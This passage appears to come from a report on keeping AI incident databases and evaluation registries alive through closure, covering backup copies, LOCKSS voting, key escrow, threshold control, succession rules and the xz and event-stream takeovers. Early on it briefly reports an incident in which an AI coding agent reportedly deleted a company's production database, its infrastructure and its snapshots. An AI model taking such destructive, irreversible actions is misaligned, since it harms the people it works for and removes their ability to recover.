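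| Copies | Chance of losing all, independent losses only | Chance of losing all, with a 0.02 shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

With three copies in place, adding a fourth lowers the total risk of losing the records by less than 0.001, while halving the shared risk lowers it by about 0.01. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure a shared risk precisely, but reducing the shared risk helps more than adding another copy whenever that risk is much larger than the chance of several separate accidents.

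Copies can be lost together if they share a cloud account, a piece of software, a funder or a government. In the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), the owner of an online course platform describes losing the platform's production database. According to the incident's title, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the database, the infrastructure around it and the snapshots. Extra snapshots that the same agent could delete would have added little protection.

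The calculation also assumes that someone replaces each lost copy within the year. If we ignore the shared cause, three copies with yearly replacement have about a 1% chance of total loss over ten years. Without replacement, the chance rises to 28%. The people who keep an archive therefore have to detect damage as well as prevent it, and damage can go unnoticed for years if nobody opens the file.

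### Copies that check each other

LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which began at Stanford University in 1999, preserves academic journals by having libraries' computers compare their copies. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a version of the checking procedure designed to withstand attacks lasting decades.

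A library's computer regularly calls a poll on each item it stores, usually a year's issues of one journal. It invites a random sample of the other computers on its list to vote. Each voter calculates a fresh digest of its own copy, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and sends it back. If the votes overwhelmingly match the caller's copy, the caller waits until the next poll. If they overwhelmingly disagree, it fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed, then checks the votes again. A result in between alerts a person to investigate, because ordinary decay damages copies one at a time and should rarely split the vote.

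In the paper's example, computers check each item every three months and a poll has about 17 participants. The procedure deliberately limits how fast anything can happen, which gives operators time to notice an attack. In simulations, even an attacker who instantly took over a third of the computers, and then kept attacking, could add at most 3.5% to the probability that a reader would get a damaged copy. That result assumes the computers run several independently written versions of the software. If every library used the same program, one bug could put all the copies at risk, defeating the purpose of keeping several.

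About 80 libraries were using the system within a few years of its full release in 2004, according to *Transparent Format Migration of Preserved Web Content*. The software is open source, so other groups can set up private networks for their own material, as *Open is not forever* (2020) describes. A handful of universities could do the same for AI safety records, though an attacker could more easily outvote a network that small.

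An incident database would need to adapt the method, because journal articles rarely change after publication and incident records often do. Editors correct dates, add reports and merge duplicates, and a poll on the live records would flag those corrections as damage. The network should store dated snapshots that nobody alters, and treat each new one as a separate item. Polls also show only whether the copies agree. If the maintainer falsified an entry before the libraries collected it, every library would preserve the false version. Comparing that version with older snapshots might expose the change, and a transparency log would make such changes harder to hide.

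### Records that nobody may copy freely

Some of the most valuable safety records should not be copied publicly. A company or employee may have reported an incident on condition that only certain people would see it. Evaluation registries keep some test questions secret because a model trained on them could score well just by memorising the answers. Organisations that hold personal data have legal duties, which can include correcting or deleting a record when the person it describes asks.

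LOCKSS is a poor fit for such records. Its designers wanted to stop powerful people from suppressing published work, so a computer that loses a passage restores it from the others. The system would treat a lawful deletion as damage unless every library agreed to it. It also opens some subscription journals to everyone once the publisher's copy is no longer available. That makes sense for a paywalled journal, but an injured patient or a whistleblower needs as much protection after an incident database closes as before.

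One alternative is encrypted deposit. The maintainer gives archives a complete but unreadable copy and leaves the key with someone else, who releases it only if a stated trigger occurs. Domain registries use a similar form of escrow. The archives can still detect damage by comparing digests of the encrypted files. The difficulty is keeping the key both safe and secret for many years. Maniatis and colleagues avoided long-term secrets because keys tend to leak over time and recovery from a leak is extremely hard. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* similarly says that digital signatures are useful for checking old files only if the keys stay secret, intact and available for decades.

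Giving more people a copy of a key makes it less likely that the key will be lost but more likely that it will leak. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of losing the key in a year and a 1% chance of leaking it. With three keyholders, the chance of losing every copy falls to 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak rises to about 3%. Splitting the key so that any two of the three holders must cooperate to use it reduces the danger from a single leak.

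Redacted copies avoid the key problem because the maintainer removes names and other sensitive details, then lets anyone store the result. The AI Incident Database does something similar in its summaries, where editors describe the harmed group first and name a person only when the name is useful and appropriate. However, redaction can remove details that a later investigator needs, such as the software version or the sequence of warnings. It can also fail, because a rare injury in a small town may identify someone without a name, and nobody can recall a public file that thousands of people have downloaded. Redaction is nearly useless for test questions because it removes the secret content that is worth keeping.

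A restricted archive keeps the full records, and its staff decide who may read them. They can check a researcher's purpose, enforce the original conditions and delete a record when the law requires it. This is the closest substitute for the original maintainer but also the most expensive, because the archive needs staff who can make those decisions for as long as the records matter. It also needs its own closure plan.

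The best choice depends on the record. Encrypted deposit suits test questions, because a successor needs the full set and the questions become much less sensitive as the test becomes outdated. A restricted archive should keep the original confidential incident reports, and redacted versions can circulate more widely so that some of the lessons survive if the archive fails. The article texts in the AI Incident Database could also go to a restricted archive, if copyright law or the publishers allowed it.

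An institution should get permission for these arrangements when it accepts a report. Recker and colleagues recommend putting a transfer clause in deposit contracts from the start, so that a repository that dissolves can pass the data to a comparable organisation. Adding the clause later means tracing every contributor, and an incident database that has just lost its staff would have nobody to do it.

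## Passing on domain names, keys and accounts

Successors who have a complete copy of an incident database still need its domain name, its publishing accounts and any signing keys, and often one person controls all of these. If that person dies or stops answering email, people who are able and willing to continue the work may have no way to publish it where its users will look.

### How successors get locked out

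In some of the stalled projects that Nesbitt describes, the only account with publishing rights belonged to a company that no longer exists. In others, the account's owner had lost the second factor, which is the phone or hardware key needed in addition to a password. Requiring a second factor protects the account if the password is stolen, but it also locks out colleagues who have only the password.

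CentOS, a free operating system built from Red Hat's commercial one, nearly lost its domain name this way in 2009. Its founder, Lance Davis, had last posted on the developers' mailing list in April 2008. *CentOS turbulence and enterprise Linux tradeoffs* (Corbet, 2009) reports that he controlled the domain, the chat channels and the income from donations and advertising. On 30 July the other developers complained in a public *Open Letter to Lance Davis* (CentOS, 2009) that he had "sole control of the centos.org domain with no deputy". Davis reappeared and met the team, and by 3 August the domain had been transferred.

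The developers could have moved a copy of CentOS to another domain without Davis. But as Corbet points out, users would then have had to redirect their machines to a new address run by a group claiming to be the real CentOS, and an impostor would ask them to do the same. The letter worked because Davis was alive and responded to public pressure.

If the domain in a maintainer's email address expires, anyone who buys it may also be able to take over the maintainer's accounts, because many sites send password resets by email. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of software written in Python, now checks periodically for expired domains to prevent this, according to PyPI (2025).

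### Python's process for abandoned packages

PyPI has a formal route for successors who cannot reach a package's owner. The rules are known as PEP 541, after the proposal that introduced them in March 2018. In his message about their acceptance, van Rossum (2018), in *PEP 541*, Python's creator, recalled that the code-checking tool mypy had got its name back this way from an owner who did not answer email. PyPI's *Name Retention* sets out the process:

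1. The would-be successor emails the owner and, if the project has a public code repository, posts a message there.
2. If that fails, the successor checks that nobody else has asked for the name, then files a request with evidence for each condition.
3. PyPI's administrators try to reach the owner at least three times, using the addresses in the owner's profile, the package's author field and its documentation or home page. They stop after six weeks.
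4. They treat the project as abandoned only if they cannot reach the owner, it has had no release for twelve months, and the owner has not been active on its home page.
5. The successor must show improvements made in their own fork and explain why a new name would not do. The administrators can still refuse if they have other reservations.
6. If a case is unclear, the administrators can pass it to a working group, which has the final say.

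Someone who wants the name for a different project must also show that the new project is notable and that people no longer use the old one. PyPI does not delete packages merely because their owners have abandoned them.

An owner who can be reached can refuse indefinitely to give up a package name. PyPI will not intervene if an owner promises a release and never publishes it, or if two former partners both want the name. The process helps when a maintainer has disappeared, but it would do nothing about an editor who answers email but has stopped deciding cases. This caution is justified because whoever gets the name can send software to everyone who installs the package. A hostile newcomer to the compression tool xz used that kind of access to distribute a backdoor.

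The process has also been slow. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports that when PyPI's first support specialist started work in July 2024, requests for names were 16 months behind and account recovery was four months behind. PyPI puts the earlier backlog for names at nine months but doesn't say when it measured it. With a 16-month backlog, someone who applied as soon as a package had gone a year without a release might not have had an answer until more than two years after that release. Nesbitt was right, at that time, that forking and renaming is usually quicker.

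By December 2025 the staff had cleared the backlog, and applicants got a first response in about a week. Over the year the staff handled more than 500 requests for names and 2,221 account recoveries. Maria also documented the support procedures for the first time. The twelve-month condition remains, so a project whose only owner disappears just after a release still has a long wait.

Sharing control beforehand avoids all this. PyPI offers organisation accounts, which let a team manage its packages together, but only 9,059 of more than 700,000 projects use one, or about 1.3%. Some of the others still have several owners.

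### Abandoned names that people still trust

In August 2024, researchers at the security company watchTowr paid $20 for an expired domain that had once hosted the .mobi lookup server, which reports who has registered each name ending in .mobi. Identity Digital came to run .mobi through a series of acquisitions. The lookup server had moved to another address, and the old domain expired in December 2023, according to *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* (Murphy, 2024).

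Many programs still used the old address. There is no good automatic way to find the right lookup server, so programmers tend to copy its address into their code from a published list. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* reports that the researchers set up their own server at the old address on 30 August. By 4 September it had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including government and military mail servers.

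Some of the queries came from certificate authorities, which could check that an applicant owned a domain by emailing the contact address in its lookup record. The researchers' server could give their own address as the contact for any .mobi name. When they began an application for microsoft.mobi, the certificate authority GlobalSign offered to send the verification message to them. They stopped there, but an attacker could have clicked the link and obtained a certificate for Microsoft's site.

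The ShadowServer Foundation, a security nonprofit, now handles the old address and passes on the correct records, which protects the programs that still use it. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, barred authorities from using these contact details to approve new certificates starting 15 July 2025. This removed a weakness that another lapsed domain could have exposed.

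Storage accounts carry the same danger. Schneier's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* describes how researchers spent about $400 registering some 150 abandoned storage locations on Amazon's cloud service. The locations received eight million requests in two months, and an attacker could have answered requests for software updates with malicious code. An incident database that keeps its images or snapshots with an outside company has to keep control of those addresses as well as its main domain. If a stranger bought the main domain, old citations could lead to altered records, and most readers would have no reason to suspect it.

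### Blocklists that blocked everyone

An email blocklist is a list of internet addresses that send spam. To check an address, a mail server looks up a domain name that contains the address with its numbers reversed, such as 4.3.2.1.example.com for 1.2.3.4. Most mail software treats any answer as "listed" and an error as "not listed". A blocklist that stops responding therefore lets spam through, while one that answers every query can block all incoming mail.

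The blocklist ORDB closed in December 2006, and for over a year queries to it timed out. On 25 March 2008 it began to report every address as listed, so mail servers that still used it rejected all incoming mail. Siles (2008) found this out when his own email provider was affected, and described it in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*. He did not know the reason, but operators have sometimes done this deliberately to make users remove a dead list from their settings.

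The spam blacklist SpamCannibal stopped working in the summer of 2017, and its domain expired the following May. The domain then pointed to a parking site that returned an answer for every possible name under it, so the blacklist accidentally listed every IP address, according to Grooten (2018), in *Expired domain led to SpamCannibal's blacklist eating the whole world*. Visitors to the website also met fake software updates, according to The Register's *SpamCannibal blacklist service reanimated by squatters, claims every IP address is spammy* (2018). Grooten thought that few organisations still used the list. Many more used SpamCop, whose domain expired while Cisco was still running it. TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder* describes the same failure, so having a large company as maintainer does not prevent a missed renewal.

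*DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), also known as RFC 6471, advises operators who are closing a blocklist to announce the closure widely and wait at least a month before shutting down. The list must never report the whole internet as listed, and the operator should keep the domain registered indefinitely so that no future owner can make it do so. The RFC also describes two test entries that let users check that a list is working. The address 127.0.0.2 should always be listed, and 127.0.0.1 should never be.

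John Levine, who runs a small blocklist, came to disagree with part of this. In *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, he argues that warnings, silence and long delays have no effect on neglected mail servers, so listing everyone may be the only way to force a repair. He tried this on misspelled versions of his list's name, but the queries kept coming for years. He also makes a better proposal, that mail software should check the two test entries every week and stop using any list that fails.

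An evaluation registry that other programs query could copy the idea with two fictitious models, one that is always listed and one that never is. A program that got the wrong result for either would stop using the registry and alert its owner. The check would catch an expired domain or a broken server, but not a competent attacker, who could reproduce both results.

### Letting any three of five people act

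Threshold control extends the idea of a split key: any m of n keyholders can act together, but fewer cannot. It can make both lockout and theft less likely. Suppose there are five holders and any three can act. When the institution needs them, each is unavailable with probability 0.2. The group cannot act if three, four or five are unavailable:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people are missing, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are missing. If an attacker has compromised each holder with probability 0.05, the same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.0012 that the attacker controls at least three.

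| Who must act | Chance the holders cannot act | Chance an attacker has control |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Any one of five | 0.0003 | 0.23 |
| Any two of five | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Any three of five | 0.058 | 0.0012 |
| Any four of five | 0.26 | 0.00003 |
| All five | 0.67 | 0.0000003 |

Requiring three of five holders to approve an action is much better than relying on a single holder, for preventing both takeover and lockout. Requiring all five makes a takeover almost impossible, but the group would fail to act about two times in three. If five people share one password, any one of them can act alone, which makes this the easiest arrangement to break into. *Signing Keys*, part of the documentation for the software update system Repository Service for TUF, uses two of five as its example, which accepts a higher risk of theft than three of five in exchange for a lower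 risk of lockout.

Even cryptographers have set the threshold too high. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three trustees to decrypt the result of its own election, and one of them lost his key. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) quotes the association's statement, which called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association had to discard the election and lowered the threshold to two of three for the next one. The new rule made it possible for two trustees to collude, which the original design had prevented. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested three of five, which would prevent any two trustees from colluding and allow decryption even if two keys were lost.

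The figures in the table assume that the holders fail independently, but holders, like archive copies, may fail together. Five colleagues at one nonprofit could all lose access on the day it closes, or one thief could steal all their keys through a shared password manager. Adding a 1% chance that an attacker compromises everyone at once raises the risk of a takeover from 0.0012 to about 0.011. Holders should therefore have different employers and store their keys in different ways.

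### Replacing keyholders

Holders also leave permanently. If each of the five holders has a 10% chance of leaving each year and nobody replaces them, there is about a one in three chance that fewer than three remain after five years. An institution needs a way to replace holders without asking all its users to trust a new set of strangers.

Under The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, keyholders use the old keys to authorize new ones. The root keys determine which other keys a user's software accepts. To change the root keys, their holders publish a numbered file that lists the new set and is signed by a minimum number of the old keys and a minimum number of the new ones, such as two old and three new. The old signatures let users' software trust the new keys, and the new signatures show that the incoming holders have working keys. A computer that has been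 switched off for years can download each file in turn and check every handover.

If an attacker steals fewer keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace them in the same way. If the attacker reaches the threshold, users have to get new keys by some other route, and according to the specification, recovering safely is nearly impossible. Lost keys can also end the chain, because once too few old holders remain, nobody can sign a valid handover, so a departing holder needs to be replaced while they can still sign.

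### What to put under shared control

One authorised person should be able to do everyday work at an incident database or evaluation registry, so that small corrections don't have to wait for several people. Actions that could lock everyone out or do lasting harm should require more than one person.

| What to share | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Registered to the institution; any administrator can renew it, three of five must approve a transfer |
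| Website, database and storage accounts | Several administrators for repairs; three of five to remove an administrator or delete backups |
| Key that signs snapshots or results | Three of five, with a handover whenever a holder leaves |
| Key to secret test questions or confidential reports | Four of five, because a leak is permanent and a delay usually does little harm |
| Mailbox that receives password resets | At least two people with their own logins and second factors |
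| Account that pays for the domain and hosting | At least two people who can pay a renewal |

Some of these services cannot enforce a threshold. Where a domain seller accepts a single login, the institution can split the recovery code among the five holders and give the administrators narrower accounts that can renew the domain but not transfer it. If the seller offers no such accounts, the institution can adopt a written rule requiring three approvals. This is weaker because one dishonest administrator could ignore it, but a successor can still learn from it whom to ask.

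The contact email address for the domain should be at a different domain. Otherwise, if the domain lapses, the seller's warnings will go to a mailbox that has stopped working.

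## Choosing successors and keeping out hostile ones

Splitting a key among several people makes it harder to lose, but somebody still has to choose those people and replace them when they leave. A founder can name a successor, contributors can elect one, an outside body can appoint one, or anyone can fork the project and see who joins them. With any of these methods, making it easier for a helpful stranger to take over also makes it easier for a hostile one.

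### Four ways to choose

When a founder names a successor, users who trusted the founder have some reason to trust the successor, and the founder has usually seen the successor's work. After attackers took over the compression tool xz, Antonio (2024), who develops a competing tool called lzip, reassured his users that a programmer who had helped him for years already knew his code. He also expected the GNU project to eventually look for new maintainers for his other programs, and said they could easily take on lzip too. But with this method one person judges the candidate, often while too tired or busy to look closely. A founder who dies suddenly may not have named anybody.

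An election can choose a successor without the founder, and the winner starts with the support of future colleagues. But the list of voters has to be hard to pad. At the AI Incident Database, a vote among experienced editors would have only a handful of voters. Giving a vote to everyone who has submitted a report would add more, but a company with an interest in the result could then have its staff submit reports to get votes.

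An outside body can appoint a successor when the founder has vanished or the contributors cannot agree, as PyPI's administrators do when they reassign an abandoned package name. People who rely on the project have reason to accept the choice if they already trust the body. However, the body may know little about the work and may have interests of its own.

Nobody has to approve a fork, but its maintainers become legitimate only if users move to it. Until then, two groups claim to be the real project.

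### The time zone database

The time zone database records the local time and daylight saving rules of places around the world, and nearly all Unix and Java systems use it. Arthur David Olson coordinated it from the start, and the US National Institutes of Health hosted it from the early 1980s until 2011. As Olson approached retirement, the volunteers who worked on the database asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, to adopt it.

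The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved a succession procedure for the time zone database's coordinators in May 2011 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2011). The final version, *Procedures for Maintaining the Time Zone Database* (RFC 6557; Lear and Eggert, 2012), requires a lead coordinator and at least one backup. The volunteers can replace a coordinator who retires, goes missing, becomes incapacitated or dies, or who does not do the job as the community wishes. PyPI's rules have no equivalent of this last ground.

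Members of the mailing list first try to reach rough consensus (broad agreement without a formal vote) on a candidate. If they struggle, IETF officials guide the discussion. The IESG then confirms the candidate, or picks one itself if the members cannot agree. An attacker who filled the mailing list with fake supporters would still need the IESG's approval.

The procedure also separates the coordinator from the means of publishing. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) stores the database and keeps a signing key that "will survive a change of TZ Coordinator". The data is in the public domain, and contributors give up any claim to what they add.

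Written rules limit the coordinator's discretion. For example, the coordinator records the time people in a place actually keep and may not set time zone policy. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the coordinator, then to the mailing list and finally to the IESG. The IESG will overturn the decision only if it was materially wrong and caused material harm.

The procedure sets no deadlines, so it's unclear how long a coordinator must be silent before counting as missing. The first handover was an easy test, since Olson's retirement was expected and a respected organisation was willing to help. An equivalent of the IESG would be hard to find for an incident database, because many of the organisations that know the field also build AI systems or take money from companies that do.

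### The AI Incident Database's change of steward

The AI Incident Database's first steward, the Partnership on AI, was one of those organisations. McGregor's original paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that technology companies funded the Partnership and that corporate partners and civil society groups shared its board. One of its working groups discussed a formal endorsement, which "proved impossible" because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people.

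In a letter to an American standards agency in August 2021, Partnership on AI (2021) still described the database as a project it supported. McGregor led the database with Christine Custis, a member of the Partnership's staff, and the code was in the Partnership's GitHub account. By 29 March 2022, AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) had announced that, with a "5x expansion of funding", the database had formed the Collaborative and was hiring. The Collaborative reached full staffing on 12 July.

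The announcement mentions the money but does not explain why the Partnership couldn't have received it. A separate nonprofit could raise funds for one purpose and hire its own engineers. It also would not need agreement on contested questions from a board that included technology companies. The failed endorsement makes this last advantage a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

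The Collaborative took over the data, the code and the website. The website kept its address, so existing citations still worked. McGregor continued as founder and editor. Custis did not join the new staff, but an early version of the AI Incident Database's *About* page includes thanks to her for her early work on the project. Growing funding also made the move easier, and the old steward did not publicly object.

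### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small JavaScript library, around 2011 and soon moved on to his own better designs. It became popular only after he had lost interest. By November 2018, programmers were downloading it more than 1.5 million times a week, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. Tarr said in Changelog's interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* that he had written more than 700 packages and had maintained this one by "basically ignoring it".

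In early September 2018, a stranger using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to spend a few hours a week on event-stream. Nobody had offered before, and he gladly handed over the publishing rights. He explained in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that sharing these rights was common practice and that the owner of a popular package gets "literally nothing" for maintaining it.

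The new maintainer made a few small fixes, then on 9 September added a component designed to steal from users of a bitcoin wallet called Copay. Some weeks after the handover, Tarr gave up access to about 340 old packages because turning down requests for help was wearing him out. He also gave up access to event-stream, since it seemed well looked after. When a user reported the malicious code on 20 November, Tarr could no longer act. npm, the company that ran the package registry, removed the code on 26 November and took ownership of the package, according to its *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

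Many people blamed Tarr for trusting a stranger. Wayne argues in *STAMPing on event-stream* that telling maintainers to be more careful cannot solve the problem. Copay relied on thousands of packages, so thousands of maintainers would all have had to avoid this mistake. No rule required anyone to check a new maintainer, and npm did not tell users that the maintainer had changed. Institutions with only a few editors can check newcomers more easily than npm could, but they also need a rule that doesn't depend on a tired founder's caution.

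### xz

Many Linux systems use xz, which Lasse Collin had maintained since 2009. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how he lost control of it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. From April 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress. One wrote that Collin had "lost interest" and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Another account sympathised, then suggested that he hand over part of the work.

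By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and Tan then gradually gained control. The accounts that had pressed Collin were probably fake, since many of their addresses appeared nowhere else online.

| Date | What Tan could do |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Receive bug reports sent to the project |
| By December 2022 | Add changes without going through Collin |
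| March 2023 | Publish new versions |
| March 2023 | Receive the results of Google's automated tests |
| January 2024 | Control the project's web page |

In February 2024, Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it in late March after noticing that logins were using too much processing power. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems.

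*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that Tan did most of the maintenance work in 2023. A funder who judged the project by its activity would have thought it was recovering from neglect. Nesbitt points out that event-stream also looked healthier during its capture, because the hostile maintainer was doing the work.

Collin got the project back because only he had access to the main website and his own copies of the code, as he explains under the name Larhzu. GitHub suspended his account as well as Tan's, but he could carry on from his own server. He disabled the web address that Tan controlled, stopped Tan from receiving the project's mail, and published clean versions on 29 May. Sam James, a long-standing contributor, became a supporting maintainer. Tukaani, the project's home site, still describes it as "mostly a single-person project", so another attacker would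 again need to win over only one or two people.

### How strict to be

Suppose 100 abandoned registers each receive one offer of help, and two of the offers are hostile. Accepting every offer gives 98 registers honest maintainers and lets attackers capture two. If stricter checks turn away half of the honest volunteers and one of the attackers, 49 registers get honest maintainers and attackers capture one. The stricter checks prevent one capture, but they also leave 49 registers abandoned that honest volunteers would have maintained.

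These numbers are invented, but they show why the right level of caution depends on the harm a capture could do. The strict policy would be a poor choice for a collection of old news reports that anyone can check, but it could be a good one for an audit body whose certificates allow dangerous systems onto the market. Offers of help are also rare, so an institution that turns away an honest volunteer may struggle to find another.

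An institution can avoid much of this trade-off by giving newcomers limited powers quickly and expanding them slowly. A new editor could draft incidents from the first day but not delete records, publish snapshots or appoint other editors. Such probation mainly deters attackers who want a quick result. Six months of it would have blocked the attack on event-stream, which came within days of the handover, but would not have stopped Tan, who waited more than a year after gaining direct access to the code.

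Two-person approval continues to apply after a newcomer has earned trust. As co-maintainer, Tan didn't need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). But approval of each code change might not have been enough. Part of the backdoor was only in the package that users downloaded, not in the public code, and the rest was in test files that few people would inspect. Collin himself had reworked an earlier change that the backdoor later relied on.

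The second person therefore has to check what the institution actually publishes. At an incident database, someone other than the publisher could compare each snapshot with the previous one and check that a logged edit explains every difference. A program could do most of this. Tarr suggested a similar check for software, in which a tool rebuilds each package from its public code and compares the result with the published package.

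A public notice period gives people time to object to a new maintainer. Wayne suggests that npm could have warned event-stream's users about its new maintainer, but doubts that many would have acted on the warning. Collin mentioned several times on the xz mailing list that Tan's role was growing, and the fake accounts used the discussion to hurry Collin. Notice would work better if it went directly to the main dependents and named the candidate's past collaborators, the candidate's employer and whoever pays for the candidate's work. Thirty days would be reasonable for a planned handover. In an emergency, a temporary maintainer with limited powers could start at once while the notice period runs.

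The institution should also be able to reverse a handover. Tarr had given up all his access and Collin had not, which explains much of the difference in how they could respond. An outgoing maintainer could keep recovery access for a year, but might disappear too. It is safer for an outside organisation to hold that access, as IANA does for the time zone database.

### Conflicts of interest and charters

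A ban on anyone with ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to run an incident database. The early *About* page of the AI Incident Database lists three voting board members, one of whom, Helen Toner, was also on OpenAI's board. The executive director, who had no vote, worked as a product manager at Google. It is more practical to publish such ties and keep people out of decisions about their own employer or an organisation they help govern. On a board of three, one recusal leaves two people who may split their vote, so the board needs a substitute or more members.

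Charters can restrain a board that has changed its mind about the mission. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the Collaborative as "chartered to advance the AI Incident Database". If the charter requires only that, the board could keep the database but record far fewer kinds of harm. A stronger purpose clause would commit the organisation to recording harms from all developers under published criteria and keeping the records open. It would also require an outside body's consent to any amendment, since a captured board could otherwise delete the clause.

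Dissolution terms determine who gets the institution's property if it closes. American tax law requires charities to commit their remaining assets to charitable or public purposes, but the recipient could be a charity with no interest in AI. An incident database should name a first and second choice of recipient and get their agreement in advance. The terms should cover the domain name, keys and unpublished submissions as well as money, and exclude any recipient controlled by a company that appears in the database.

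### When a company offers to rescue the database

Suppose the grant that pays an incident database's two editors is about to end. A large AI developer offers to pay them, host the site and take over the organisation. The database lists 80 incidents involving the developer's products, and nobody else has made an offer.

If independent archives have recent copies, the existing records can survive without the developer's help. The developer's money would keep the service running, but taking control would also give it authority over the site and influence over the editors' judgement. It could make itself look better without deleting anything, by demanding stronger evidence for each incident, leaving difficult cases in the queue or no longer counting near harm. Readers might notice the faster website and larger staff but not these changes.

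The database could accept the money if the nonprofit kept the domain, the keys and the final decision on every incident. The developer would pay at least a year in advance and have no board vote or say in hiring. It could still dispute an entry publicly, because the AI Incident Database has accepted responses from organisations involved in incidents since 2022 (McGregor, 2022, *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*). It should not get the benefits that the AI Incident Database has offered sponsors from the AI safety and compliance industry, including direct input into the database's development and early access to data. A company with early access could press the editors to change an entry before the public saw it.

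Editors who depend on the developer for their salaries may favour it without being asked. Outside editors could test for this by judging a sample of submissions without seeing the staff's decisions. If the staff accepted 40% of submissions about the developer and the outsiders accepted 60% of the same ones, the board would need to find out why. A similar gap in submissions about other companies would suggest that the staff were stricter in general.

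If the developer insists on control, the database's maintainers should refuse, even if they then have to stop adding incidents. The database would miss new harms from every company, but readers could see the date it ended, which is easier than working out which incidents a biased editor left out.

### When to fork

An open licence lets editors leave a captured institution and continue its work elsewhere. They should start from the last snapshot made before the takeover and keep the existing incident numbers. They should number new incidents in a different style, such as B-1 and B-2, so that they don't clash with the captured institution's. The editors should also explain the split publicly and ask the largest dependents, such as the maintainers of charts and research datasets, which version they will use.

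People can fork a project only while its data is available. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes a map of AI incidents called "Where in the World is AI?" that nobody had updated since 2021 and whose database had become inaccessible. Anyone who wanted to continue the map would have needed an earlier copy of the data.

The OECD's catalogue lists 49 forks of the AI Incident Database's code, but a group with a copy of the code could not necessarily run the database. A serious fork would need editors, money and a new domain. It would also lack the full report texts and pending submissions, which the open licence excludes. Users might not follow it, either. Nesbitt writes that when software projects split, many users stay on the last version before the split because they don't want to back the losing side. Some forks eventually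 rejoin the original, as io.js did with Node, but two incident databases that reunited would have to reconcile every case they had decided differently.

The threat of a fork can restrain a bad owner, but it can also unfairly pressure an honest one. One of the accounts that pressed Collin told another user to wait for a new maintainer or fork xz. If an incident database is merely slow, its critics should first offer to help under the normal probation rules. Forking is justified if the people in control hide or falsify records or refuse to follow their published criteria, and if at least two experienced editors are ready to continue the work.

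## Detecting failure and bringing in a stand-in operator

Nobody can replace a maintainer until someone notices they have gone, and people who fall ill or lose interest often don't announce it. People who depend on the institution need a rule for how long to wait before acting when a maintainer goes silent. They also need someone who can keep the essential services running while they look for a permanent successor.

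### How long to wait

Avelino and colleagues needed a rule like this to decide which developers had abandoned a project, so they tested five. They measured the gaps between each core developer's consecutive commits. The developer came back after every gap, so a rule was wrong if it would have declared the developer gone during one.

| Silence before the rule declares someone gone | Core developers never misjudged | Misjudged at least once |
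|---|---|---|
| Three months | 38% | 62% |
| Six months | 59% | 41% |
| One year | 82% | 18% |
| 18 months | 91% | 9% |
| Two years | 95% | 5% |

They chose one year, which corrected 55% of the six-month rule's errors. Each longer rule corrected a smaller share of the errors that remained.

The test counts false alarms but not the time lost waiting when a maintainer has left for good. It also doesn't give the chance that a particular silent maintainer will return. Suppose 100 editors behave like these developers, with at most one long break each, and 50 of them eventually leave for good. A six-month rule would raise 41 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so about 45% of its alarms would be false. A two-year rule would raise five false alarms, but a database with one editor would go two years without new incidents before anyone acted.

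An institution can avoid this dilemma by responding in stages. After a month's silence, an outsider can phone the editor, which does no harm if the editor is on holiday. Handing control to someone else should require stronger evidence, such as a long silence and several unanswered messages. If each of the 41 editors who took a six-month break had a 10% chance of missing every message, only about four would wrongly lose control. The true number would probably be higher, because an illness that stops someone from working may also stop them from answering.

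### Activity that hides an absence

Many software projects use bots to update the outside components they rely on. These bots can keep committing changes after all the people have left, so a funder who checks only the date of the latest commit will think the project is active. Bot commits would help Avelino and colleagues' method detect the departure, because it compares each developer's last commit with the project's newest one. But that method also fails if the bot commits from the maintainer's own account.

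An incident database could look just as healthy, because software could keep collecting news articles, drafting summaries and publishing weekly snapshots for months after the last editor stopped reading them. Human activity can also be misleading, as it was when the attacker was doing most of the work on xz.

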